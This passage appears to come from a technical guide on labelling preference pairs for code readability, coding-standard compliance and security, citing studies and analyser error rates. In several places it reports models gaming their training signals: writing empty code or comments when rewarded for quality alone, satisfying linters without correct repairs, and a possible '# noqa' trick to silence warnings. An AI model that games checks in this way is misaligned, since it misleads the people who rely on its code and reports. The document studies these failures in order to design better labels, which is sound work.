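Here $M$ is the complexity, $E$ the number of edges, $N$ the number of nodes, and $P$ the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single function. The version with conditions has eight nodes: three conditions, four return statements and the exit. Each condition leads to two possible next steps, giving six edges, and each return statement leads to the exit, giving four more. The complexity is $10 - 8 + 2 = 4$.

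A quicker method is to count the decisions and add one. The table version has two decisions (whether there is another entry, and whether the age is high enough for it), so its complexity is 3. The one-liner has none, so its complexity is 1, the lowest possible. Cyclomatic complexity doesn't measure how hard each route is to follow.

The score is also easy to lower without making a program simpler. Tools usually score each function separately, so splitting one long function into four gives four low scores, even if the reader has to jump between them to follow a single calculation.

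### Comments, names, smells and learned scores

Comment density, the share of lines that are comments, is 40% in this function:

```python
def f(p, r):
    # Multiply p by r.
    x = p * r
    # Return x.
    return x
```

The comments repeat the code and don't explain what `p` and `r` are. Deleting the comments and changing the function's signature to `sales_tax(price, rate)` would help the reader more, although the comment density would fall to zero.

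Names can make a large difference on their own. Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, give an example of two functions that are identical except that one is called `r_w` and the other `reverse_words`. But an automatic naming rule can check only the form of a name, and `r_w` satisfies the usual Python rule of lowercase words joined by underscores. So does every name in the following function:

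```python
def remove_duplicates(items):
    sorted_items = set(items)
    return len(sorted_items)
```

It counts the distinct items. It removes nothing from the list and sorts nothing, so the names are worse than meaningless ones.

Warnings from code-smell detectors can be silenced without improving the code. A programmer can get rid of Pylint's warning about too many arguments by packing them all into one list:

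```python
def book_room(details):
    return reserve(details[0], details[3], details[1])
```

The function now has a single argument, but the reader has to search elsewhere to find out what `details[3]` contains.

Researchers have also trained models to predict how people rate the readability of code. Buse and Weimer published one in 2009, and Posnett and colleagues published a simpler one in 2011. Models of this kind rely on surface features, such as the length of lines or the number of loops. The following lines are short and contain no loop, so they could well get a high score:

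```python
a = x[0]
b = x[1]
c = a - b
d = c * c
```

The single line `squared_error = (predicted - actual) ** 2` is longer and much clearer.

None of these measures tests maintainability directly. A direct test could make the same change to both versions, such as adding a separate price for visitors over 80, and compare how many lines change and whether anything else breaks.

Pushing a model towards these measures can also make it less accurate. Gao and colleagues steered three models towards more comments, better names and lower cyclomatic complexity by adding vectors to their internal activations, without retraining. The more strongly they steered, the worse the models became at picking the correct program out of four. At the settings they recommend, accuracy fell by between 0.28% and 0.95%. That is small, but a multiple-choice test doesn't measure how often the steered models would write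 broken code.

### Pairs built from measurements

Yin and colleagues applied three automatic measures to their test-passing contest solutions.

| Criterion | Measured with | Chosen response | Rejected response | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | Pylint | a solution without smells | a solution with a smell | 9,077 |
| Complexity | Radon, a tool that computes cyclomatic complexity | the least complex solution | the most complex solution | 3,392 |
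| Conciseness | token count | the shortest solution | the longest solution | 3,349 |

For complexity and conciseness, each problem supplied at most one pair. The code-smell pairs come from only 2,809 problems, about three pairs per problem, because each type of smell in a problem's solutions could supply its own pair.

This way of labelling takes little compute, is repeatable and needs no judge. The labels correctly show which solution scores better on the measure, but they may not match which one readers find easier to follow. The shortest solution to a contest problem may well resemble the one-line ticket function. The rule also has no minimum gap, so solutions with complexities of 3 and 4 can form a pair if they are the lowest and highest for their problem. And since Radon scores each function separately, the label for a solution with several functions can depend on whether the scores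 are added or averaged. Yin and colleagues don't state which they did.

Models easily learn to score well on these measures. Before training, 30.0% of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's working solutions were less complex than the reference solution. After supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the complexity pairs, the share rose to 96.2%. For conciseness, it rose from 43.3% to 94.9%. The same measures labeled the pairs and scored the results, and nobody asked programmers whether the new code was easier to read.

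### CodeUltraFeedback

Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024), in *CodeUltraFeedback*, took the opposite approach and let a model judge readability from a written description. Theirs was an early large dataset for qualities other than correctness, with 10,000 instructions and 40,000 responses. They built it as follows:

1. Take 10,000 programming instructions from an existing collection and assign 2,000 to each of five preferences: instruction following, code explanation, complexity and efficiency, readability, and coding style. ("Complexity and efficiency" means speed and use of resources.)
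2. For each instruction, pick four models at random from a pool of 14. Give each model the instruction together with one of ten principles for the assigned preference, also picked at random.
3. Have GPT-3.5-Turbo read the four responses together, rate each from 1 to 5 on the assigned preference, and give its reasons.
4. For preference training, use the highest-rated response as the chosen one and the lowest-rated as the rejected one. If several share the highest or lowest rating, pick one of them at random.

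One readability instruction calls for a ternary search, which finds a value by repeatedly dividing a range into three, with an illustration of each important stage. GPT-4's response scored 5, DeepSeek-Coder's 4, Mistral's 3 and CodeLlama-13B's 2. GPT-4's response is therefore the chosen one in the pair, and CodeLlama-13B's is the rejected one.

The judge gave CodeLlama's answer a 2 because it found the comments too sparse, though it called the code clear. Comments weigh heavily in the score because the scoring template mentions comments or documentation at every level of its scale. That makes sense for an instruction that calls for explanations, but applying the same template to all 2,000 readability instructions can lead the judge to reject clear code for having few comments.

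The selection rule has no minimum gap between ratings either, so if all four responses get a 4, the label is random. The builders also didn't run the code before choosing the pairs. In a separate check, Weyssow and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave similar ratings to programs that passed their tests and programs that failed, so a chosen response may not work.

They trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct on pairs from 9,500 of the instructions and kept the other 500 for testing. They first gave some versions of the model supervised fine-tuning on about 100,000 other examples. The table gives the average rating out of 10 across all five preferences. Both judges compared the model's responses with reference answers from GPT-4-Turbo.

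| Training | Rated by GPT-3.5-Turbo | Rated by GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.46 | 4.72 |
| SFT only | 5.83 | 5.84 |
| DPO only | 6.79 | 5.08 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 |

GPT-3.5, which had labelled the pairs, rated the model 1.25 points higher when DPO followed supervised fine-tuning, but GPT-4's ratings differed by only 0.01. The model most likely learned to write code that GPT-3.5 rates highly, which is only partly the same as writing better code. The pairs were still useful, since DPO on its own raised GPT-4's rating from 4.72 to 5.08.

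The effect on correctness was mixed too. DPO alone raised the model's HumanEval pass@1 from 37.9% to 42.3%. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised it to 51.2%, but adding DPO afterwards lowered it to 43.1%. Weyssow and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the pairs, which rewarded coding preferences rather than correctness.

Themis, a later dataset by Paul and colleagues, is far larger than CodeUltraFeedback and draws partly on real code changes. But it combines readability and maintainability into a single criterion, so its labels can't show that the ticket function with conditions is easier to read while the one with a table is easier to change. The largest change is that in newer work, programmers judge the code themselves.

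### How far experts agree about style

Mokhova and colleagues collected the expert ratings of commenting, modularity, complexity and readability described earlier. In their study, modularity is the number of functions and modules divided by the number of lines, and complexity is how running time and memory use grow with input size. This kind of complexity has little to do with cyclomatic complexity.

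For commenting and modularity, a small model, CodeGemma-7B, rewrote existing Python programs that scored low into versions that scored high. These were checked by hand for differences in style. About 14% of the new versions produced different output when run, which was attributed to random test values and minor formatting.

The complexity and readability pairs consist entirely of human-written programs from public collections. The readability pairs were chosen using a formula that predicts several readability-related scores from surface features such as line length and the number of comments and loops. A pair was kept only if one program was both more readable and less complex than the other. This excludes pairs in which one program is more readable but also more complex, where a rater's judgment would be most useful.

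The raters were 73 experts with a background in software engineering who had all passed a test on telling such versions apart. Three of them rated each pair on the six-point scale. They also saw a description of how the two programs differed, such as one having minimal comments and the other extensive comments, so they are unlikely to have disagreed because someone overlooked the difference.

| Quality | Pairs | Average gap between two experts' ratings |
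|---|---|---|
| Commenting | 765 | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 706 | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1,030 | 1.67 |
| Readability | 442 | 1.49 |

Two people who picked from the six options at random would differ by 1.94 points on average. Compared with that figure, the experts agreed about commenting no more than chance would predict, and about modularity only slightly more than chance. The comparison is rough, because people who stay near the middle of the scale differ less even when they choose at random (by 1.25 points on average if they use only the four middle options). The lower figure for readability may therefore reflect real agreement, cautious raters, or the selection of pairs without conflicts.

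### How consistent the models are

Mokhova and colleagues also tested whether 13 language models have stable preferences. Each model first chose between two descriptions, such as "extensive commenting" and "minimal commenting", and then, in a new session, between two programs that fitted those descriptions. The researchers repeated the test with the options in the opposite order. Choosing at random would score about 50% in both columns of the table below, which covers six of the models.

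| Model | Choice of code matched choice of description | Same choice after the order changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 68% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 50% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% | 63% |

Qwen3-8B looks consistent only because it kept choosing the same position, regardless of what was there. GPT-5 mini was least affected by the order of the options, but in three out of four cases it chose the program that contradicted its stated style preference, which is too often to be random guessing. Asking both questions in one session or adding examples helped some models but not others.

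Five of the models then rated the pairs on the experts' six-point scale. The overall distribution of GPT-5 mini's ratings was similar to the experts', especially for readability. But on individual pairs, its ratings differed from the experts' mean by 1.85 points on average, the second-worst result of the five. So a model can match the overall distribution of human ratings and still predict poorly which program people prefer in a particular pair.

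Among 20 cases where GPT-5 mini and at least one expert disagreed about complexity, some came from unstated assumptions. For example, the model preferred code that is fast on average, while the expert may have been thinking of the worst case. In other cases, the model based its choice on comments or the use of a popular library, which had nothing to do with the question.

Newer models may do better, but these results are a good reason to be careful with a single judgment from any model. A builder can show the judge the two programs in both orders and drop the pair if the choice changes. With GPT-5 mini, this would remove more than a third of the pairs. The choice should also be based on the code itself, since a model's stated preferences are a poor predictor of what it will pick.

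### Keeping, discarding or attributing a pair

A readability pair is worth keeping if both versions pass the same tests and readers with different experience prefer the same one. The misleadingly named `remove_duplicates` function and its correctly named copy should qualify, as should the ticket function with conditions and the one-liner. Automatic measures are useful for finding candidates if someone then confirms that the difference matters to readers.

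As with other criteria, it is better to treat a small difference in score or a slight preference as a tie. A two-to-one vote among three experts is also weak evidence, because experts agree little about commenting.

Raters can also disagree because their tastes differ consistently, and then the pair is still useful if the dataset records whose taste it reflects. The builder can check for consistent tastes by looking at each rater's choices across many pairs. In the study by Mokhova and colleagues, each expert rated roughly 89 or 176 pairs, which should be enough to see whether someone regularly prefers sparse comments. If a rater's choices show no such pattern, the disagreement is probably noise.

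When the taste follows a pattern, it belongs in the prompt, like the purpose of the random number in the earlier example. The prompt could include the sentence "This team comments only on code that would surprise a reader." The same method works for the two ticket functions. The version with a table should be preferred if the prompt includes the fact that prices change every month, and the version with conditions should be preferred if the prompt is a request for a first example of an `if` statement.

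## Making pairs for compliance with a coding standard

Compliance is easier to label than readability because the rules are already written down. A linter can check many of them, so a builder can label thousands of pairs without human judgments. But every standard has rules that tools can't check, and most allow justified exceptions to some rules.

### What the standards demand

| Standard | Main aim | Example of a rule |
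|---|---|---|
| PEP 8 | consistent, readable Python | indent with four spaces |
| MISRA C | C without its most error-prone features | give a local variable a value before reading it |
| CERT C | C that resists attack | leave room for the character that ends a string |

PEP 8 is the least strict. It lets a project's conventions override its rules and advises programmers to ignore a rule that would make the code less readable. MISRA C began in the car industry in 1998. *MISRA C, for Security's Sake!* (2017) describes how programmers later wanted a standard for security, wrongly believed that MISRA C covered only safety, and turned to CERT C, which first appeared in 2008. The two standards overlap considerably; for instance, both forbid reading a variable before it has a value.

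### Rules, directives and deviations

MISRA C calls its requirements guidelines and divides them into rules and directives. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2021), in *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines*, count 175 guidelines in the version current at the time. Checking a rule requires only the source code and the language implementation (the compiler and its settings, which determine things like the size of an `int`). Checking a directive also requires outside information, such as a design document. Directive 3.1, for example, requires all code to be traceable to documented requirements. Neither a linter nor a person can check this from the code alone, so a pair about this directive needs the requirements in its prompt.

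Linters cannot fully check some rules in a coding standard. MISRA marks certain rules as undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for every program, so tools miss some violations or raise false alarms. Other rules apply to the whole system. Rule 8.6, for example, allows only one definition of a shared function across all files, which nobody can check by looking at a single generated function. The easiest pairs to label therefore concern decidable rules that apply within one file.

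Each guideline also has a category, which determines whether a project may depart from it:

- **Mandatory:** the code must comply, without exception.
- **Required:** the code must comply unless the project records a formal deviation, with a written argument for it.
- **Advisory:** the code should comply as far as is practical. A project should document violations but needs no formal deviation.

Deviations are a normal part of using MISRA C. Bagnara and colleagues explain that a project should deviate when compliance would make the code worse or block access to the hardware. The ban on recursion is a required rule, so a project could justify a deviation for a recursive function whose depth has a fixed limit. If the linter that labels pairs for that project isn't configured for the deviation, it will reject code that the project allows. The prompt should state the deviation, and the linter's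 settings should match it.

### From a linter report to a label

The simplest label comes from counting violations and choosing the response with fewer. Suppose the request is for a C function that counts the readings above 100. This is response A:

```c
uint32_t count_high(const int32_t r[], uint32_t n)
{
    uint32_t count;
    for (uint32_t i = 0U; i < n; i++) {
        if (r[i] > 100) {
            count++;
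        }
    }
    return count;
}
```

And this is response B:

```c
unsigned int count_high(const int r[], unsigned int n)
{
    unsigned int count = 0U;
    for (unsigned int i = 0U; i < n; i++) {
        if (r[i] > 100) {
            count++;
        }
    }
    return count;
}
```

Response A never gives `count` a starting value, which breaks Rule 9.1, a mandatory rule. The function starts counting from whatever the memory happens to contain. If that is zero, A even passes its tests. Response B works, but in five places it uses a basic type such as `int` where Directive 4.6, an advisory guideline, recommends a type that states its size, such as `int32_t`. (Tools can check this directive quite well, and MISRA C++:2008 classes the same guideline as a rule.)

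A raw count gives A one violation and B five, so A becomes the chosen response and the model learns to leave variables without a value. Severity weights can correct this. With $n_k(y)$ for the number of violations of category $k$ in response $y$, and $w_k$ for the weight of that category, the penalty is

$$S(y) = \sum_k w_k\, n_k(y)$$

and the response with the lower penalty wins. The table uses invented weights of 25 for mandatory, 5 for required and 1 for advisory guidelines.

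| Response | Mandatory | Required | Advisory | Raw count | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

B now wins by 20 points. A minimum gap of 5 would keep this pair and treat two responses as tied if they differed by only four advisory violations. But if B had 26 advisory violations, it would lose again. Since MISRA allows no deviation from a mandatory guideline, it is better to use the mandatory guidelines as a pass/fail check and apply the weights only to the others.

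The categories are easy to obtain. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) notes that MISRA checkers, including the free static analyser Cppcheck, commonly report the category of each violation. The 2016 edition of CERT C also scores every rule from 1 to 3 on how serious a violation is, how likely it is to cause a vulnerability and how easy it is to repair. The rule's priority is the product of the three scores, from 1 to 27. For labelling pairs, it would be better to leave out the repair score, because ease of repair doesn't affect which response is safer. PEP 8 has no severity levels, so the builder has to choose the weights.

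Whatever the weights, programs should still have to pass the tests to be considered. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, describes models that learned to write empty code or only comments when training rewarded quality alone. If the penalty is divided by the number of lines, a model can also lower it by padding the program.

### MetaLint

*MetaLint* (Naik, Baghel and colleagues, 2025) used linter reports to make preference pairs for a model that reviews code. The model reads a source file and a description of one rule, with examples, then lists the lines that break the rule or reports that there are none. The training labels for Python came from Ruff, a linter with more than 800 rules.

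After supervised fine-tuning on about 53,000 examples, the model answered each prompt five times at different levels of randomness. Naik and colleagues scored each answer by comparing its lines with the linter's. If $P$ is the set of lines in the answer and $L$ the set that the linter flagged, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|P \cap L|}{|P| + |L|}$$

which is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they have no line in common. Say Ruff flags lines 12, 30 and 47.

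| Lines in the answer | Correct lines | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 15, 30, 47 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 12, 30 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.50 |

Naik and colleagues kept a pair if the scores differed by more than 0.2. Here the answer with only line 12 is the rejected response in two pairs, one with each of the other answers. The scores of the two better answers differ by only 0.06, so they don't form a pair.

They then trained the model with DPO and tested it on a mix of familiar and new Ruff rules, and on 536 hand-checked examples of 15 Python recommendations that Ruff doesn't cover. One of these recommendations covers the choice between `random` and `secrets` discussed earlier, which depends on what the code is for. The table gives F-scores in percent for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. "Detection" measures whether the model identified that a file breaks the rule, and "location" whether it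 identified the right lines.

| Training | Ruff rules, detection | Ruff rules, location | Hard rules, detection | Hard rules, location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 14.4 | 25.9 | 8.8 |
| SFT | 45.0 | 29.7 | 13.8 | 2.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 78.7 | 66.1 | 70.4 | 25.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on the hard rules, while DPO improved it greatly. Naik and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly memorises the training rules and that preference training helps the model apply new ones. Fine-tuning was still necessary, because a reasoning version of the model that skipped it and went straight to DPO scored close to zero. Many of that version's pairs contained badly formatted answers, which caused the low score. Even after DPO, the model still had difficulty locating violations of the hard rules.

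Raising the minimum gap between the scores in a pair from 0.2 to 0.5 improved location on the Ruff rules from 67.5 to 70.6 but lowered detection from 77.3 to 71.6, because the model produced more false alarms. The share of files without violations had a larger effect. When the pairs included none of these files, the model found 96% of violations, but only 63% of its reports were correct. Including all of them raised the share of correct reports to 86% but reduced the share of violations found to 42%. Naik and colleagues chose to include 5% of them.

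The chosen response in MetaLint is a more accurate list of lines, so these pairs don't teach a model to write compliant code. Much of the method could still be used for that purpose. A builder could sample several programs for one request, run the linter on each, and pair those whose penalties differ enough. Requests where the rule doesn't apply would replace the files without violations, similar to the ordinary-task pairs in ProSec. Nobody has shown that the same gap or proportions would suit code writing.

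MetaLint also puts the full text of the rule in the prompt, which should help a code model follow a rule it hasn't seen before. Naik and colleagues trained another model on the same files with only a general instruction to find quality problems, and it scored 0% on the hard rules. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an answer counted only if it named the right recommendation, and a model that had never been given the list of recommendations could hardly do that.

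The trained reviewer could label pairs for rules that linters don't cover. The version in the table wrongly flagged 24.5% of the clean files in the hard test. A version that reasons before answering flagged only 5.1% of them but missed about half of the real violations. The reasoning version would be the safer labeller, because most of its errors would turn a usable pair into a tie.

### Lint repair at ByteDance

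ByteDance used reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs to train a model to repair code that its linters had flagged (Li, Long and colleagues, 2025, *BitsAI-Fix*). For each warning, the model writes several patches. A patch earns 0.3 if the code compiles and another 0.7 if the warning disappears, and it loses 0.1 for each redundant change.

The base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, repaired 53.8% of 2,271 test cases in the programming language Go. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 65.5% and reinforcement learning to 84.7%. The penalty for redundant changes had little effect on the repair rate but a large effect on the patches:

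| Reward | Repaired | Patches with redundant changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a repair, otherwise 0 | 82.8% | 6.2% |
| Partial reward for compiling | 84.0% | 7.6% |
| Partial reward, with the penalty | 84.7% | 1.7% |

The same rewards could label preference pairs. Pairing a repair that earned 1.0 with one that earned 0.8 because of two redundant changes would teach the model to avoid unnecessary edits. Such edits matter to the tool's users. In one case, a developer rejected a patch that fixed a possible number overflow but also changed error messages and added extra return statements.

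A "repair" in these figures means that the code compiles and the warning is gone, which is also what most of the training rewarded. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model tends to learn to satisfy the compiler and linter instead of making correct repairs. They therefore collected the fixes that developers made and rewarded patches for resembling them. Over several weeks of these updates, the share of repairs that senior engineers judged correct rose from 73.7% to 84.8%. In a preference dataset, a developer's accepted fix would be a good chosen response, and a failed patch for the same warning would be the rejected one.

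Other projects use linters to reward ordinary code writing. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) uses a score from Ruff as one of four weighted parts of its reward. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) reports that a similar quality reward improved code quality without reducing correctness.

### How well models follow MISRA

In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), Umer asked five free chatbots for C++ code that computes checksums, numbers used to detect errors in transmitted data. Umer required full compliance with MISRA C++ in the prompt, then checked the programs against the standard's 2008 edition with PC-lint Plus, a commercial static analyser.

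| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations | Different rules broken | Compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | 4 | no |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | 8 | yes |
| Copilot | 68 | 25 | 9 | yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | 9 | yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | 14 | yes |

None of the programs complied fully. The comparison used one request, one program per chatbot and models that are now outdated, so it can't rank the chatbots, but it does show how raw violation counts can mislead. The program with the fewest violations didn't compile. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of sample data. Without the code that only tests the checksums, ChatGPT's program broke a required rule once and DeepSeek's eight times, which reverses their order. A builder should therefore lint only the requested code and count repeated violations on the same line once.

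Umer also showed three of the chatbots one of their violations each and asked for a correction, and all three removed it. ChatGPT's program had this line:

```cpp
return static_cast<std::uint16_t>((sum2 << 8U) | sum1);
```

C++ converts the 16-bit `sum2` to a larger type before shifting it, and the rule requires the program to convert the result back immediately:

```cpp
return static_cast<std::uint16_t>(
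    static_cast<std::uint16_t>(sum2 << 8U) | sum1);
```

The two versions return the same number, so no test can distinguish them, but they make a clean compliance pair. The rule exists because the larger type can cause unexpected results in other code. For example, shifting an 8-bit number left by four places and back again should clear its upper four bits, but C++ keeps them because it does the shifts in the larger type.

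*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, October 2026) made a much larger comparison, between generated code and 822 functions from AUMOVIO, a supplier to carmakers. Its simple pattern checkers were inspired by MISRA and AUTOSAR (a set of standards for car software), so the results don't measure compliance with either. The company's C functions had 2.45 violations of the coding rules on average, while those from Qwen3-32B, which had the rules in its prompt, had 1.22. In C++ the company's code did better, with 0.84 violations compared with 1.25 for the best model.

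The generated C code probably wasn't safer. It checked nearly every pointer before use, which gets better results from the checkers. The engineers often left out a check because the calling function had already made it, but the checkers analyse only one function at a time, so they miss the earlier check. Preference pairs labelled this way would teach a model to repeat every check, which takes up memory and makes a program's timing harder to analyse. Zinovyeva and colleagues also didn't compile or test the generated functions.

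No public dataset of preference pairs for MISRA C, MISRA C++ or CERT C appears to exist. Restricted access is one likely obstacle, since using the MISRA standards requires a licence and Zinovyeva and colleagues can't release AUMOVIO's code, rules or checkers. The closest existing pairs are probably those that Yin and colleagues labelled with Pylint, which checks some PEP 8 conventions along with code smells.

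### Suppressed warnings

Most linters let programmers turn off a warning with a comment. This line runs whatever Python code is in `text`, which is dangerous if the text comes from a user:

```python
result = eval(text)  # noqa: S307
```

Ruff's rule S307 normally flags `eval`, but adding the comment `# noqa: S307` makes Ruff skip that line. The line then counts as compliant, and a model trained on such labels can learn to add the comment instead of avoiding `eval`. Ruff has an option to ignore these comments, and for other linters the dataset builder can delete them before checking. If a project has approved a deviation, the builder should enter it in the linter's settings, so that exemptions don't depend on comments in the response.

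### Differences that a formatter removes

Many style violations concern only spacing, line breaks or quotation marks. A formatter such as Black fixes these in a moment, so there is little point in training a model to avoid them. The builder can run the formatter on both responses before the linter, and drop the pair if the formatted responses are identical. The remaining pairs differ in choices a formatter can't make, such as names or the use of recursion.

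This step could remove a good deal. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,179 working Python functions written by models with human versions of the same functions. The styles differed most in formatting and in how the code expressed individual statements.

### Conflicting styles and changing rules

Two projects can have conflicting rules. PEP 8 recommends function names like `read_file`, but another team may prefer `readFile`, a style used in some older parts of Python's standard library. The remedy is to put the relevant rule, or a few lines of the project's code, in the prompt. A builder who wants one general model can instead leave out the rules that projects disagree on.

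Standards also change. MISRA C:2004 required every function to have a single exit point, at its end, but the 2012 edition made this rule advisory. A C version of the earlier ticket-price function, with its four return statements, would therefore receive a much smaller penalty under the newer edition. PEP 8 used to recommend breaking a long formula after an operator such as `+`, but since 2016 it has suggested breaking before the operator. The linter pycodestyle has a warning for each style, so with both turned on, a line break on either side of the operator is a violation.

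Each pair should record the edition of the standard and the linter's version and settings. When a rule changes, the builder can rerun the linter on the stored responses and relabel the pairs with almost no effort, which isn't possible with labels from human experts.

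## How far a static analyser's verdict can serve as a label

A static analyser can relabel a whole dataset in minutes or hours, but security warnings are less conclusive than style warnings. A linter can count a function's arguments directly, so if it reports six, there are six. A security analyser reports an injection flaw when it finds code that resembles one, and an attacker may not be able to exploit that code.

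### How an analyser finds a weakness

The simplest method is pattern matching. Bandit turns a Python program into a tree of calls, arguments and assignments, then runs a set of checks on the tree. Semgrep, an analyser for many languages, uses rules that look like the code they should find. This one matches any call that hands a command to a shell:

```
subprocess.run(..., shell=True, ...)
```

The dots stand for any other arguments. The rule matches both a fixed, harmless command and text that a stranger typed into a web form.

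Data-flow analysis is meant to separate the two by following data through the program. CodeQL stores the code in a database and runs queries on it. A query lists the sources where untrusted data enters (such as a form field), the sinks where it could do damage (such as a database query), and the functions that make data safe. CodeQL reports any path from a source to a sink that doesn't pass through one of these functions. Semgrep can also trace data, but less precisely.

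Bandit should flag the string-joining `find_user` function from earlier, because it has a check for SQL built from strings. CodeQL normally wouldn't, because `name` is only a parameter and nothing in the function shows that it comes from a user. If the function were part of a web application that passed it a form field, CodeQL could trace the whole path from the form to the query. Data-flow analysis therefore works less well on lone functions. Many analysers also need code that compiles, so they can't be used on much function-level code, as *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* points out.

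Tracing data also involves approximations. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, give an example from the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java programs with known verdicts. In simplified form:

```java
map.put("keyA", "a_Value");
map.put("keyB", param);        // from the web request
String bar = map.get("keyA");
Runtime.getRuntime().exec("echo " + bar);
```

The command uses the fixed text stored under `keyA`, so the user's input never reaches it. CodeQL and Semgrep both warn of command injection anyway, because they don't track which value belongs to which key. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes how CodeQL gives false alarms where its analysis is conservative, and misses flaws that depend on exact values, the path through the program or run-time behaviour.

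### What the code alone doesn't show

Some warnings are wrong because of where the code will run. BaxBench, a set of web-application tasks, requires each server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, since the tests connect from outside the server's container. A Semgrep rule flags this address. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, models that received the warning while writing code removed the required address in 79 of 83 cases, which made the server unreachable. Preference pairs labelled with this rule would train a model to make the same mistake.

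Faulty business logic causes the opposite error:

```python
def get_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    return invoices.find(invoice_id)
```

If customers may call this function, any of them can read everyone's invoices. The flaw is a missing ownership check. An analyser has no dangerous call to match or unsafe path to trace here, so it would need the company's rules to report the flaw.

A check can also be present but inadequate. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) describes a program that uses a text pattern to restrict redirects to example.com. The analysers reported nothing, although the pattern may let through an address such as `https://example.com@evil.com`. A browser treats the part before the @ as a username and opens evil.com.

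Other flaws only become apparent when the program runs. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) took 654 Python files in which neither Bandit nor Semgrep had found anything. They had a model look for weaknesses and attack the suspected ones in isolated containers. The attacks succeeded in 83 files, or 12.7%. The most common flaw was uncontrolled use of memory or computing time. The 12.7% doesn't carry over to ordinary code, because most of the successes came from one collection of deliberately risky programs. The same model both proposed and confirmed the flaws. Every suspected case of weak randomness counted as confirmed, perhaps because the model only had to show that a generator wasn't cryptographic.

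### Measured error rates

An analyser's measured error rate depends on what the researchers accept as the truth. Firouzi and Ghafari used human review. One reviewer labelled 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written and revised, and a second checked 108 of them, with almost perfect agreement (kappa 0.94). *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) ran attacks against 28,984 working programs written by models. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* used security tests for the SecEvalPlus benchmark, live attacks for BaxBench, and a model judge for RiskyPy. RiskyPy's builders kept only tasks on which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution.

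| Study and code | Analyser | Truth from | Flaws missed | Flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | human review | 66% | 33% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Semgrep | human review | 46% | 48% |
| *A.S.E 2.0* | static queries | attacks | 40% | 13% |
| *Static Analysis Guidance*, SecEvalPlus | Bandit or Semgrep | security tests | 94–96% | 17–25% |
| *Static Analysis Guidance*, BaxBench (DeepSeek-V4.1-flash) | Bandit or Semgrep | attacks | 68% | 61% |
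| *Static Analysis Guidance*, RiskyPy | Bandit or Semgrep | model judge | 6–20% | 39–52% |

The last column means little without the share of all the code that was vulnerable. On SecEvalPlus, 75% to 83% of flags were right, but 62% to 87% of all working programs were insecure, so flagging programs at random would have been right nearly as often. On BaxBench, attacks succeeded against 38.6% of the flagged applications and 41.0% of all working ones. CodeQL's flags were more informative in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, where 67% of the flagged programs were vulnerable, compared with 39% overall.

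None of these ground truths is perfect. The human reviewers looked only for the weakness that each task was meant to provoke. In *A.S.E 2.0*, variants of the original attack broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original. For RiskyPy, two engineers agreed on only 66% of 50 programs, although the model judge matched them on 85% of the programs they agreed on. The way RiskyPy's builders chose the tasks also explains much of its low miss rate.

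Xiong and Zhang found even more false alarms in the Java benchmark. CodeQL flagged 68% of the safe programs, Semgrep 75% and SonarQube, another widely used analyser, 95%. Joern flagged only 7% but missed 92% of the vulnerable programs. Many of the safe programs contain traps like the one with the map, so the false-alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary code.

### What the errors do to preference pairs

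Suppose a model has written 1,000 responses, 300 of them vulnerable, and an analyser flags 60% of the vulnerable ones and 10% of the safe ones. These rates are invented.

| | Vulnerable | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 70 | 250 |
| Cleared | 120 | 630 | 750 |

Twenty-eight percent of the flagged responses are safe, and 16 percent of the cleared ones are vulnerable. Randomly pairing each cleared response, as the chosen one, with a flagged response gives four kinds of pair, depending on whether each response is actually safe or vulnerable.

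| Rejected response | Chosen response | Share of pairs | The label is |
|---|---|---|---|
| vulnerable | safe | 0.72 × 0.84 = 60.5% | right |
| vulnerable | vulnerable | 0.72 × 0.16 = 11.5% | without a real difference |
| safe | safe | 0.28 × 0.84 = 23.5% | without a real difference |
| safe | vulnerable | 0.28 × 0.16 = 4.5% | reversed |

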